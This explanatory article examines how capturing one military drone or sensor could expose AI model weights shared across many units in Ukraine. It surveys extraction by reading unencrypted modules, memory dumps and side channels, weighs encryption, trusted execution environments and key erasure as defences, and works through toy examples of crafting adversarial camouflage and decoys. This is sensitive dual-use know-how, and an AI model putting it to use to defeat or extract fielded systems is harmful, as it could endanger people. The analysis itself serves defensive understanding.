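# Captured military AI models and attacks on every unit that runs the same weights

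## Why does it matter that many units run the same model?

Armed forces increasingly put AI models on drones, sensors and munitions. An edge model runs on the device itself, without a link to a server. Its response to an image or a sound depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Copying weights costs almost nothing, so a manufacturer can load the same ones onto ten thousand drones. A model whose identical weights run on many units of a force is called a shared model.

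An adversary who recovers one downed drone may also get its model's weights, and can then work out a camouflage pattern or decoy that fools the model. The same trick may fool other drones that run the same weights. *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a burglar who cannot experiment on a bank vault's security camera, but can buy a cheap home camera that runs the same model and practise on that. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about phone apps.

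### What the models do on board

Most of the public detail comes from Ukraine. Much of it is from the study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers.

On a small strike drone, the model takes over at the end of the flight. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a camera and computer board for about $50 to $100 that fits the common types of first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by watching the drone's own video. The pilot finds a truck in the picture and flips a switch. From then on, one algorithm follows the truck, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the truck's outline. CSIS estimates that such guidance raises the share of strikes that succeed from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. ZIR,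 another Ukrainian module, starts earlier in the sequence. Its object detector, a model that finds and labels objects in an image, can pick out infantry, trucks, artillery and tanks from a kilometre away. An adversary can defeat a detector by preventing it from recognising the target, but to defeat a tracker they have to break a lock that the pilot has already set.

A reconnaissance drone uses its model to sort what the camera records. The Vector, made by the German firm Quantum Systems, carries an Nvidia computer that processes imagery in flight, though the company was still developing the target recognition software at the time of the CSIS study. Some counter-drone sensors use sound instead of a camera. Ukraine's Zvook stations, which cost about $500 each, collect sound with microphones and a curved mirror, and a shoebox-sized computer distinguishes drones and cruise missiles from cars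 and birds.

Of the three, the strike drone has the strongest reason to keep its model on board. Russian units surround valuable equipment with jammers that block radio signals within 200 to 300 metres, so the drone's link tends to fail in the last seconds of the approach, when guidance matters most. Hills and buildings also cut the link. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, a drone with computer vision can continue to its target after losing the link. Euromaidan Press (2026) describes long-range drones with models that compare the ground below with satellite images loaded before launch. Everything the drone needs therefore flies into enemy territory with it, and some drones come down intact. Russia appears to run the same risk, as LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) mentions wreckage from a July strike on Zaporizhzhia by a drone that had chosen its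 own target.

### Two ways to be wrong

A detector scores each candidate object and reports the ones above a threshold. An adversary can try to cause a false negative by pushing a real tank's score below the threshold, so that the drone passes over it. The adversary can also try to cause a false positive by pushing a plywood tank's score above the threshold, so that the drone attacks it.

The consequences of fooling a model differ between systems, partly because of the people involved. *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes a drone whose AI identifies targets and leaves the operator to choose among them. A decoy therefore has to fool both the model and the operator. The model won't propose a tank that is hidden from it, but the operator may still spot the tank in the video. With Zvook, false alarms are also dangerous, because Ukrainian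 crews keep many radars switched off to avoid drawing fire and turn them on when the acoustic stations raise an alert. Someone who could trigger alerts at will could induce crews to reveal the radars' positions.

### What knowing the weights changes

A toy detector might measure three things about an object, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how straight its edges are, how hot its engine is and how long its barrel is. The weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, in that order. The detector multiplies each measurement by its weight, adds up the results and reports a tank if the total exceeds 0.5. A tank that measures 0.8 on all three gets a total of 0.8.

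An adversary with white-box access knows a model's full structure and weights. They can see that heat counts for half the total, cool the engine until its heat measures 0.1, and bring the score down to 0.45. Hiding the edges completely would have left the score at 0.64, and the drone would still have reported a tank. The cooled tank is an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model give a wrong output. An adversary with black-box access does not know the weights and can at most observe outputs, so they have to send out tanks under different covers and watch which ones the drones attack.

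An adversary without the weights can also use a surrogate model, a stand-in that it trains or obtains in order to design attacks on a model it does not hold. Suppose the adversary trains one on its own pictures of tanks and ends up with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Cooling the engine to 0.1 is no longer enough, but cooling it to 0 lowers the surrogate's score to 0.48, and the surrogate misses the tank. The real detector gives the same tank a score of 0.40 and misses it too. This is called transfer, when an adversarial example made against one model also works on a different model. Transfer can fail. A third detector with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 would give that tank 0.64 and report it.

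Real networks have millions of weights, and transfer between them is similarly patchy. Shumailov and colleagues took two image classifiers of the same design, with different random starting points in training, and altered images slightly to fool the first. Its accuracy fell from 91 percent to 18. The second one's fell from 94 percent to 50, so about half of the images no longer worked as intended. An identical copy would not have offered even that much resistance, because it computes the same answer from the same image. (In the field no two drones record quite the same image, which is a separate obstacle.)

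NIST (2025), the US standards institute, writes in its guide to attacks on machine learning that white-box attacks operate under "very strong assumptions" and that black-box attacks are the most practical. That is reasonable for a model on a company's server, but less so for one that a force sends against the enemy on thousands of units. NIST's general definition of white-box access includes the training data, which a drone has no reason to carry. For designing adversarial examples, however, white-box access requires only the model's architecture and parameters, and a drone must store both to run the model on board.

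### Why forces share a model anyway

Labelled combat footage is expensive. Ukraine's defence ministry lacked the staff to annotate images when it began building its dataset, so volunteers and private firms did part of the work. The ministry now offers developers 5 million annotated frames through one platform, and more than 100 companies use a second one, Brave1 Dataroom. The American market is moving the same way. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the firm Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone models on a collection of that size. Pooled data may make different products' models more alike, though it does not give them the same weights.

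Testing and supply both favour using fewer models. The ministry's team tests models on a separate set of images, which includes tanks in odd colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. Ten models would need ten rounds of testing, and crews would have to learn the quirks of each. Fitting the ZIR kit to a new type of drone can take from several weeks to a month, so a module that already works on the common frames has a large advantage. Ukraine also codifies such modules to NATO standards, which speeds up purchasing. The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module has been codified, according to UNITED24 Media, and a complete drone with it costs $448.

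Easier updates may be the best argument for running the same model on every unit. When a new kind of drone appears over Ukraine, the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings for training, and then upgrades the stations remotely so that all of them recognise the sound. UNITED24 Media reports that software updates for the TFL-1 take minutes to install. A force with fifty different models would have to repeat the training and testing fifty times, or leave some units without the update.

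The Ukrainian force does not run on a single model. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counts more than 70 AI and computer vision systems in use against targets, and more than 200 companies that make AI-enabled drones. CSIS found that developers prefer small models for particular cameras and tasks, because these are more accurate on drone footage than one large model and run on cheap chips. Variety also has some military support as a defence. Writing in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, in December 2025, Shaza Arif urged forces to rely on different and independent kinds of sensing so that an attack on one channel does not disable the whole system. The realistic worry is therefore that a captured model would expose the units in one product line, rather than the whole force.

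Some product lines are very large, however. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI strike kits for combat drones* (2025) describes a contract worth around $50 million for 33,000 kits from Auterion, a Swiss-US company. Each kit is a small Skynode computer with a camera and a radio that turns a hand-flown drone into one that can follow a moving target from up to a kilometre away. Rozouvan's *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (2026) reports that a year later Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall began to deliver 50,000 Shrike drones with the Skynode S on board. The operator marks a target on the video, and the drone locks on and flies itself into it. Dozens of Ukrainian military units also use a drone that carries the TFL-1, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

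These public reports give the quantities, sponsors and general function of the modules, but not the number of model versions in service or whether the weights differ by camera, batch or mission. Units within a batch most likely share identical weights, since manufacturers normally load software that way, but this is an inference. Deliveries that stretch over months, with updates along the way, could easily leave several versions in the field at once.

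### Five links

For one captured drone to endanger the rest, five things have to happen in order:

1. The adversary captures a unit with its electronics intact.
2. It recovers a working model from the unit.
3. It uses the model to design an attack, such as a pattern or a decoy.
4. The attack works outdoors, with real distances, weather and camera angles.
5. The attack also works on other units, before the force replaces their model.

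Each step can fail. A drone may burn, encryption may protect the weights, and a printed pattern that fools a detector in the laboratory may do nothing at 300 metres in drizzle. Each step depends on the one before, so the probabilities multiply. If each of the five steps had a 50% chance of success, a figure chosen only for illustration, a given drone would have a 1 in 32 chance of leading to a successful attack on the others.

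A force loses many drones. If each of fifty lost drones gave the adversary an independent 1 in 32 chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − (31/32)^50, or about 80 percent. The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, because all fifty have the same protection. If good encryption defeats the adversary on the first drone, it will probably do so on the fiftieth. A shared design can therefore make the defence either hold or fail on every drone.

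Even a completed chain would matter only to the extent that it worked better than what the adversary could do without a captured model. Both armies in Ukraine, for example, already use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and camouflage.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Armies faced a version of this problem with ciphers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher system that many commanders would use over a long period. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without harm. Only the key has to stay secret, and the third requirement is that correspondents can change it at will. Kerckhoffs reasoned that if too many people hold a system that needs secrecy, any engagement involving one of them could compromise it, and he would have condemned the codebook on that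 ground alone.

A shared model is much like a shared codebook. Anyone who relies on the secrecy of its weights is in effect using them as a key, and they make a poor one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, says that a legitimate secret must be easy for its owner to replace and impossible for an adversary to extract. Every unit carries the weights, so their secrecy depends entirely on how well each unit resists extraction. To replace them, a force has to retrain, retest and reinstall the model. Unlike a new cipher key, which is independent of the old one, a new model trained on the same images may share some of the old model's weaknesses.

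Kerckhoffs's principle allows units to share identical weights, but not to rely on keeping them secret. A force would lose little if the enemy captured its model, provided the model still gave right answers when attacked by someone who knew it completely. NIST describes most of the available defences as empirical and limited, so this is hard to achieve at present. Another option is to give each unit its own secret. Shumailov and colleagues built *Sitatapatra* to do this, with a different key in each device's network. A force could also change its models often, as it changes its keys. Kerckhoffs thought the ability to change keys essential, but he also called it a deceptive advantage that an army would be wrong to count on through the upsets of a long campaign.

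## Can an adversary get a working model out of a captured unit?

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack, published on 24 August. An operator had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where its onboard software was to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone had no antenna for contact with an operator, and it flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. It struck an apartment building before reaching the tanks.

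Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin inside the drone, a small computer for robots that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, so the investigators could view the terrain images that the drone used for navigation and read code that showed which kinds of object it would attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that modules from intact test drones were not encrypted either. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two wrecks with such modules, and that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so the account of what was on it comes only from the Ukrainian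 side.

In terms of the five links, Ukraine had captured units with their electronics intact and could read what was on them. The weights were presumably as readable as the images stored beside them. None of the reports shows anyone using the weights to design an attack, or even running the recovered model on a bench, though Ukraine would have good reason to keep quiet about any attack it had built.

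Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) lists other Russian weapons that contain the same type of module, including the S-71M cruise missile, the V2U strike drone and a version of the Shahed-136 with a camera. Jackson's *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (2026) counted nine Nvidia entries among the 6,377 components in Ukraine's public database of parts from Russian weapons. However, recovering a computer does not necessarily mean recovering a working model. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) says only that the Orin in the S-71M "may indicate" the use of AI, and the reports of missing encryption concern only the Molniya.

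### What a unit carries

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI on phones, describe a stored model as a package. It contains the network's structure and weights, the labels for its outputs and a specification of the input it expects. A drone or sensor may hold several other useful things besides:

| Item | What an adversary learns from it |
|---|---|
| Weights and structure | How much each feature counts, and so which changes to a target would lower its score |
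| Class list | Which objects the unit looks for, and which it ignores |
| Thresholds | How far a score must fall before the unit stops reporting a target |
| Preprocessing | How the software crops, shrinks and adjusts the camera image before the model gets it |
| Maps and terrain images | The planned route, and perhaps the target area |
| Logs | What the model reported on earlier runs, and with what scores |

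The class list is probably the easiest of these to use, since using it requires no knowledge of machine learning. Once the Ukrainians knew that the Molniya's software had been trained to recognise parts of petrol stations, they could warn station owners and cover or move the tanks.

Thresholds and preprocessing matter more to someone who already has the weights. In the toy detector from the previous section, cooling the engine lowered a tank's score to 0.45, under the threshold of 0.5. If the force had set the threshold at 0.4, the drone would still have reported the tank, and an adversary who knew only the weights could not have known whether cooling the engine would hide it. Preprocessing limits how much of a camouflage pattern's detail reaches the model. If the software shrinks a picture from 1,920 pixels across to 640, a stripe three pixels wide becomes one pixel wide, and anything finer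 blurs away.

### From a file to a working model

A model file copied from a device is not always ready for use. Developers convert models into compact formats that run fast on small chips, and these formats often leave out the functions needed to calculate how a small change in the input would change the output. White-box access is so valuable because it allows an attacker to make that calculation.

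*Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of an obstacle this is by trying to convert 244 models from Android apps back into a form that supports the calculation. Existing conversion software managed only 16. After the researchers dealt with the causes of the errors, 92.6 percent converted, and in most cases their outputs were nearly identical to the originals'. Attacks built on the converted models succeeded 89 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for earlier attacks that used surrogates. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites another project that got about 83 percent of the models it took from apps to run. An adversary therefore needs to do some specialist work to get around the compact format, but most of that work carries over to the next model in the same format.

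An adversary who fails at conversion can still power up an intact module and feed it pictures. This allows slower methods that copy a model by querying it, though it does not reveal the weights.

### Encryption and the key on board

An encrypted model can't be read without the key, so encryption would have stopped the investigators in Zaporizhzhia if they could only copy the module's storage. But an ordinary processor has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, so a readable copy sits in memory while the model runs. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), which describes recovering a model from a Google component for phones, points out that someone with full control of a running device can take that copy.

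The best statistics on how often this works come from phones. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran a model on the device, 41 percent of which stored it unprotected. For apps with encrypted models, the researchers tried a deliberately simple method that waited for the app to decrypt the model, and it succeeded on 66 percent. App developers often buy models from the same few suppliers, so the 18 distinct models the researchers recovered served 347 apps.

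*THEMIS* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for defenders. In a pilot study on several real apps, an existing method of the same general kind failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Developers can write their own decryption routines, which makes it hard to find the moment of decryption automatically.

These rates are hard to apply to drones. The phone researchers had working devices that they could restart as often as they liked, while an army may get only a cracked, water-damaged circuit board. But an army also has specialists, money and, in a long war, many captured boards to work with. Still, the 66 percent figure is evidence that encryption often fails against a fairly small effort when the device can decrypt the model by itself.

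A military unit usually has to carry both its encrypted model and the key, or everything needed to work out the key, into enemy territory. A company's server can wait for an employee to enter a password, and a phone can wait for its owner's PIN, but a strike drone that has lost its link can't get the key from anyone.

A crew could load the key just before launch and keep it only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. A crash that disconnected the battery would then erase the key, but a drone that came down with its battery connected would still hold it. A brief power fault in flight would also erase the key, and the drone could not restart its model. The method suits an unattended acoustic station even less, because the station has to restart by itself after every power cut. Sending the key by radio would make the unit depend on a link again, which the edge model was meant to avoid.

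The more common approach is to keep the key inside the chip. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a design in which an adversary can easily get the encrypted model, but the device derives the decryption key from another key that only a protected part of the processor can read. The encryption also detects changes to the file. Without that check, an adversary could flip bits in the encrypted weights, watch how the outputs changed and gradually learn about the model.

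Secure start-up supports this encryption by letting the chip run only software that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. An adversary therefore cannot install their own program to decrypt the model on the chip and copy it out. The signature check does not protect against flaws in the manufacturer's own software, because that software is validly signed. It also does little for an unencrypted module like the Molniya's, since an adversary can remove the storage and read it on another computer.

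### Protected areas of the processor

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that isolates selected code and data from everything else on the device, including the operating system. If the whole model ran inside a TEE, an adversary who controlled the rest of the device would not find a readable copy in ordinary memory.

Speed is the main obstacle to keeping a whole model inside a protected area of the processor. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) explains that protected areas on ordinary processors have lower throughput than a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in a neural network, and that moving data in and out adds further delay. Protected areas also have little storage, so designs such as *MirageNet* (2026) put as little as possible inside and keep most of the model outside in disguised form.

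The toy detector can illustrate such a disguise. Its weights are 0.2 for edges, 0.5 for heat and 0.3 for the barrel. The protected area shuffles them, multiplies them by ten and sends the GPU the numbers 5, 3 and 2. The GPU does the heavy multiplication, and the protected area, which stores the shuffle and the factor, recovers the right answer from the result. Someone who reads the GPU's memory gets the three numbers but doesn't know which belongs to heat.

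Suppose, however, that the developers had started with a public backbone, a pretrained network that they adapted to their own task. Its weights were 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30, and adaptation changed them only a little. The adversary can match the two sets of weights by size, conclude that the 5 belongs to heat, and work out the factor of ten from the totals. Real disguises are far more elaborate, but a related public model still gives an adversary something to compare the secret model with.

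Researchers have been proposing and breaking disguises of this kind for several years. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) lists about ten schemes that shuffle, scale or mask the weights in different combinations. One of them alters only about 0.002 percent of the weights and keeps the true values in the protected area. Another, ArrowCloak, was a response to an attack on earlier schemes, and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* then broke it. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) found further flaws even though it assumed the protected area was perfectly secure against physical attack. That assumption favors the defender, because an adversary who has captured a drone can physically attack its chip.

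*Amulet* (2025) includes a mathematical proof that its disguised weights carry no information about the originals. If the proof and the implementation are sound, an adversary learns nothing by comparing the disguised weights with a public backbone. However, the secret needed to undo the disguise is still stored in the chip, and the proof does not cover an adversary who extracts it physically.

Much of this research deals with large language models, which are far too big to fit in a protected area. The small detectors that Ukrainian developers prefer might fit inside one whole, so a drone could run one without having to disguise its model. The language-model studies can't show whether the drone could then process video fast enough to steer by.

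### Leakage from the chip

A processor's faint electromagnetic emissions vary with the numbers it is handling. Someone who knows the inputs can guess a weight, predict how the emissions would vary if the guess were right, and compare the prediction with measurements. Cryptographers have used this principle against smartcards since the 1990s. The attack needs no software flaw, and encrypted storage does not prevent it, because the chip has to compute with the unencrypted weights.

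*CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) showed that emissions from the Jetson Nano, an older module, were enough to tell 15 popular network designs apart. Recovering weights is much harder. On the Nano, *BarraCUDA* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered 9,564 of a network's millions of parameters, all from the first two layers. On the Jetson Orin Nano, which belongs to the same Orin family as the module investigators found in the Molniya, it recovered only 316 parameters from the first layer of the same design.

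After days of collecting measurements, the researchers needed about five minutes to recover each weight on the Orin. At that rate, a model with five million weights would take about 48 years on one computer, or 17 days on a thousand. The actual time would be longer, because each measurement in the deeper layers mixes four weights, which raises the number of possibilities to test from 256 to about 4.3 billion. According to *BarraCUDA*, a full extraction was beyond the researchers' own resources but within those of a well-funded company or state. The method also needs a working module that the adversary can feed inputs, and a crash may not leave one.

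In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) improved the technique by extending it to the faster arithmetic units on the Orin Nano, which larger networks commonly use, and by reducing the number of measurements needed. They also detected leakage from a metre away through glass, though from a desktop graphics card. More important for a captured drone, they note that developers often take a public model and change only a small share of its weights, so an adversary has to recover only that share. A detector adapted from a public backbone would therefore take much less work to extract than its size suggests.

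Some protections also leave the network's structure exposed. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, inferred networks' structure from the pattern of reads and writes between a GPU and its memory. They didn't need to see the data itself, so encrypting it would not have stopped them. Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong answer, succeeded 75.9 percent of the time when developed on a surrogate model with the right structure, compared with 14.6 to 25.5 percent without knowledge of the structure.

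Shielding the chip and shuffling the order of its calculations would both make leakage harder to exploit, but shuffling slows the model down. When the *BarraCUDA* team reported its results to Nvidia, the company advised users to prevent physical access, which a force can't do for a drone it sends across the front line.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a 2026 review by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, reports more known attacks than available protections. In another review, Huang and colleagues agree that the protections are partial, but add that many of the attacks depend on strong assumptions about how developers deploy their models. This debate hardly matters for a force that ships modules without encryption, because the adversary needs none of these attacks to get the model.

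### Erasure and tamper response

A unit could also destroy its secrets before the adversary gets to them. The fastest way is to erase the key, which is a few dozen bytes long, and leave the encrypted model in place. A strike drone's warhead may destroy the secrets when it explodes, but some of the Russian drones around Zaporizhzhia failed to detonate and stayed largely intact.

The hard part is deciding when to erase. *Protecting Drones In the Event of Compromise or Capture* (2026), a white paper from the American defence electronics company Mercury, proposes that a drone wipe its data as soon as it loses contact or detects tampering, and promises that a captured drone will then yield "nothing of value". The paper is a vendor's description of its own approach and offers no test results to support it. Loss of contact is also a poor trigger for a drone meant to keep flying when its link is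 jammed, because anyone with a jammer could make it wipe its model in mid-flight.

Other triggers also have problems. A hard impact is a sensible sign of a crash, but it may cut the power before the erasure finishes. A timer that wipes the key after the longest possible flight works only if the clock keeps running. Tamper sensors can detect that someone has opened the case, and a small separate battery can keep them active after a crash. They stop a soldier with basic tools more reliably than a laboratory, which can let the battery run down or study several identical units to locate the sensors. A sensitive trigger also raises the risk that the drone's own crew will disable the drone by handling it roughly before launch.

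When every drone runs the same model, erasing the key has to work nearly every time. Suppose erasure fails on 5 percent of captured drones, an illustrative figure, and the failures are independent because they come from random crash damage. If the enemy captures fifty drones, the chance that at least one still has its key is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. Encrypting each drone's copy with a different key would not help, because decrypting one copy reveals the weights they all share.

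Testing before deployment can find some of these failures. In a study for the US Air Force, the National Academies called strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, probably most, adversarial attacks, but warned that the service's testing process cannot cover every potential breach of an AI model. The study's non-binding recommendations include several layers of defence and tests of how far the system's performance degrades in operation.

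## How do known weights help someone design an input that fools the model?

Suppose an adversary is running a captured drone's object detector on its own computer. Because it has the weights, it can repeat the calculation the developers used to train the model, but keep the weights fixed and change the picture instead.

### Training in reverse

In training, a developer gives the model a picture with a known label, such as "tank", and measures how wrong the answer is. This measure, called the loss, is near zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Software then calculates, for every weight, whether raising it slightly would increase or reduce the loss, and by how much. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient. The software changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats the process with more pictures.

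An attack uses the same procedure with the other half held still, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in *Lecture 11*, notes from a university course on deep learning. The adversary leaves the weights alone, calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves the pixels in the direction that increases it. As a formula, the adversary tries to

maximise L(f(x + d), y), with the size of d at most e.

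Here x is the original input, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, and d is the adversary's change, with one number for each number in x. The model with its captured weights is f, so f(x + d) is its answer to the altered input. The correct label is y, and L is the loss, which compares the answer with that label. The largest change the adversary allows itself is e.

Without a limit on the size of the change, the problem would be trivial, since the adversary could replace the picture of the tank with one of an empty field. Mądry and colleagues list several ways to limit it. One caps the change to any single pixel, another caps the overall distance between the two pictures, and others permit small rotations and shifts. Researchers usually set the limit low enough that a person would not notice the change. An army that paints its vehicles has less need to hide the change, because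 people expect camouflage on a tank. But it can repaint only its own tank, not the sky or the road, and the crew must still be able to drive the tank.

The choice of limit also matters to the defender. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats defining the permitted changes precisely as the first step towards any guarantee of resistance. A guarantee against faint pixel changes would offer little assurance against a net covered in bold stripes.

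With the weights, this search takes little computation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that the standard training calculation gives the gradient efficiently, and one run covers every pixel. Without the weights, someone who could read the detector's exact score would have to alter a million pixels one by one to estimate the same gradient for a one-megapixel picture. Better search methods need far fewer trials, but a drone in flight does not report its scores to the enemy.

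### A detector with four inputs

The toy detector in the first section had only positive weights. Real models also learn features that count against an object, so this section uses a detector, A, that measures straight edges, leafy texture, heat and dust, each from 0 to 1. Their weights are 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and −0.4, in that order. A adds up the weighted measurements as before, then adds a constant called the offset, which is −0.32. If the resulting score is above zero, A reports a vehicle.

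A truck's four measurements are 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Its score is 0.30 − 0.06 + 0.40 − 0.12 − 0.32 = 0.20, so A reports it. A developer who trained A further on this picture would change the weights, perhaps to 0.56, −0.28, 0.85 and −0.37, and raise the score to about 0.27. The adversary wants to lower the score and can change only the measurements.

Let the limit e be 0.15 for each measurement. The adversary looks at the sign of each weight, lowers the measurements that count in favour of a vehicle and raises those that count against it. The table shows the effect on A and on a detector B with different weights.

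| Feature | Change | Weight in A | Effect on A's score | Weight in B | Effect on B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight edges | −0.15 | 0.5 | −0.075 | 0.1 | −0.015 |
| Leafy texture | +0.15 | −0.3 | −0.045 | −0.6 | −0.090 |
| Heat | −0.15 | 0.8 | −0.120 | 0.7 | −0.105 |
| Dust | +0.15 | −0.4 | −0.060 | 0.6 | +0.090 |
| Total | | | −0.300 | | −0.120 |

A's score drops from 0.20 to −0.10, and A misses the truck. With one common formula for the loss, the loss rises from 0.60 to 0.74. No other change within the limit would lower the score further. An adversary who didn't know the weights and tossed a coin for the direction of each change would end up with one of 16 equally likely combinations, and only two of those would hide the truck.

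Physical constraints can still make the attack fail. If the crew can't cool the engine, the other three changes lower the score by only 0.18, to 0.02, so A still reports the truck.

The best change also depends only on A's weights, not on this particular truck, so the same change would hide any vehicle that scores below 0.30, provided that it doesn't push any measurement past the end of the scale. A single change doesn't work as reliably on real networks, but NIST describes work in which researchers found one small pattern that made a classifier get most images wrong when added to them. An army would much prefer one such design for all its trucks to a separate calculation for each.

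B has weights of 0.1, −0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 and an offset of −0.27. It also gives the unaltered truck a score of 0.20, so this picture alone can't distinguish the two detectors. Dust lowers A's score but raises B's, perhaps because A's training pictures included many dusty roads without traffic, while B's showed trucks driving in convoy. The extra dust that helps to fool A therefore keeps B's score from falling below 0.08, and B still reports the truck.

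If the adversary doubles every change to 0.30, B's score falls to −0.04 and B misses the truck too. In this direction, any change above 0.10 fools A and every identical copy of A that gets the same measurements. To fool B, the change must exceed 0.25, which is two and a half times as large and may be more than paint and netting can produce. Different weights make the attack harder here, but they don't rule it out.

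B is not inherently harder to fool than A. An adversary who captured B instead would lower the dust reading rather than raise it, and would fool B with a change just above 0.10. Someone who held both could leave the dust reading unchanged and change the other three measurements by 0.15. That lowers A's score to −0.04 and B's to −0.01, so both miss the truck.

### From four inputs to a million pixels

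A change of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 is large, but Goodfellow and colleagues explained why much smaller changes can be enough in a real picture. A linear detector might have 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. A change of 0.004 per input is about one step on the brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. An adversary who knows the sign of each weight can push every input in the direction that lowers the score, for a total drop of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 0.4. If the adversary doesn't know the signs and picks directions at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.004, a hundred times less.

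Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. The model got 1.6 percent of ordinary digits wrong, but 99 percent wrong after they made each pixel lighter or darker, whichever increased the error, by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read the altered digits. They proposed that deep networks share this weakness because developers build them from largely linear parts, which are easier to train.

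The toy detector helps explain why direction matters, but it is a poor guide to how far a single calculation stays accurate. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how a network's output changes along the line from a normal picture to an adversarial one. The slope of the output changed at many points along that line, significantly more than along lines in random directions.

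The adversary deals with this by taking small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues report that this works much better than taking a single large step. Each recalculation needs the weights, so a working copy of the model is more useful than a single list of its sensitivities. They also describe experiments on small images in which searches from many random starting points reached similar losses. If that holds for larger models, an adversary doesn't need a lucky starting point.

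The linear picture also helps to explain transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that models trained on the same task learn similar weights because they pick up the same real regularities, so changing an input in the same direction tends to cause errors in all of them. A and B agree on edges, leaves and heat, and differ only on dust. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to replace leaked models, cites theory and experiments showing that transfer weakens as models become more different.

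### Any error or a chosen one

The formula above describes an untargeted attack, in which any error counts as success. In a targeted attack, the adversary picks a wrong label t and minimises L(f(x + d), t) to move the model's answer towards t, not just away from y.

The toy detector has only two answers, so causing any error is the same as causing a specific one. The goals differ if a model scores an object 3.0 as a tank, 2.5 as a truck and 1.0 as a tractor, and reports the highest. To cause any error, the adversary only has to close the 0.5 gap between tank and truck. To get "tractor", the adversary has to close the 2.0 gap between tank and tractor and also keep the truck score below the tractor score.

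Many military purposes need the harder version, in which the model must give a particular wrong answer. A drone that mistakes a tank for a truck may attack it anyway, so the tank's crew needs the model to classify the tank as something the drone ignores. A decoy is worth building only if the model classifies it as something worth attacking. The list of classes recovered from a captured unit would show which wrong answers would suit each purpose.

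Attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer also seem to transfer less well. In *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Yan and Tan (2019) built attacks to make one model give a chosen wrong label, then tried them on retrained models. When a retrained model got the picture wrong, its answer tended to be unpredictable. Goodfellow and colleagues had found more agreement in their tests on handwritten digits. When a simple linear model and a deep network both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 percent of the time. With a third, very different kind of model, the figure was 54.3 percent.

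The two results are compatible. Goodfellow and colleagues altered pictures to push them away from the right answer without choosing a particular wrong one, so different models may have made the same natural confusions. An adversary who picks the label in advance can't rely on those shared confusions. If so, a captured copy is more useful to someone who wants to build a convincing decoy than to someone who would accept any mistake.

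### One pattern for many views

A pattern calculated to fool the model in one photograph may fail in the next frame when it is painted on a net over a tank. The tank's image changes with the drone's angle and height, the light, and the camera's noise and blur.

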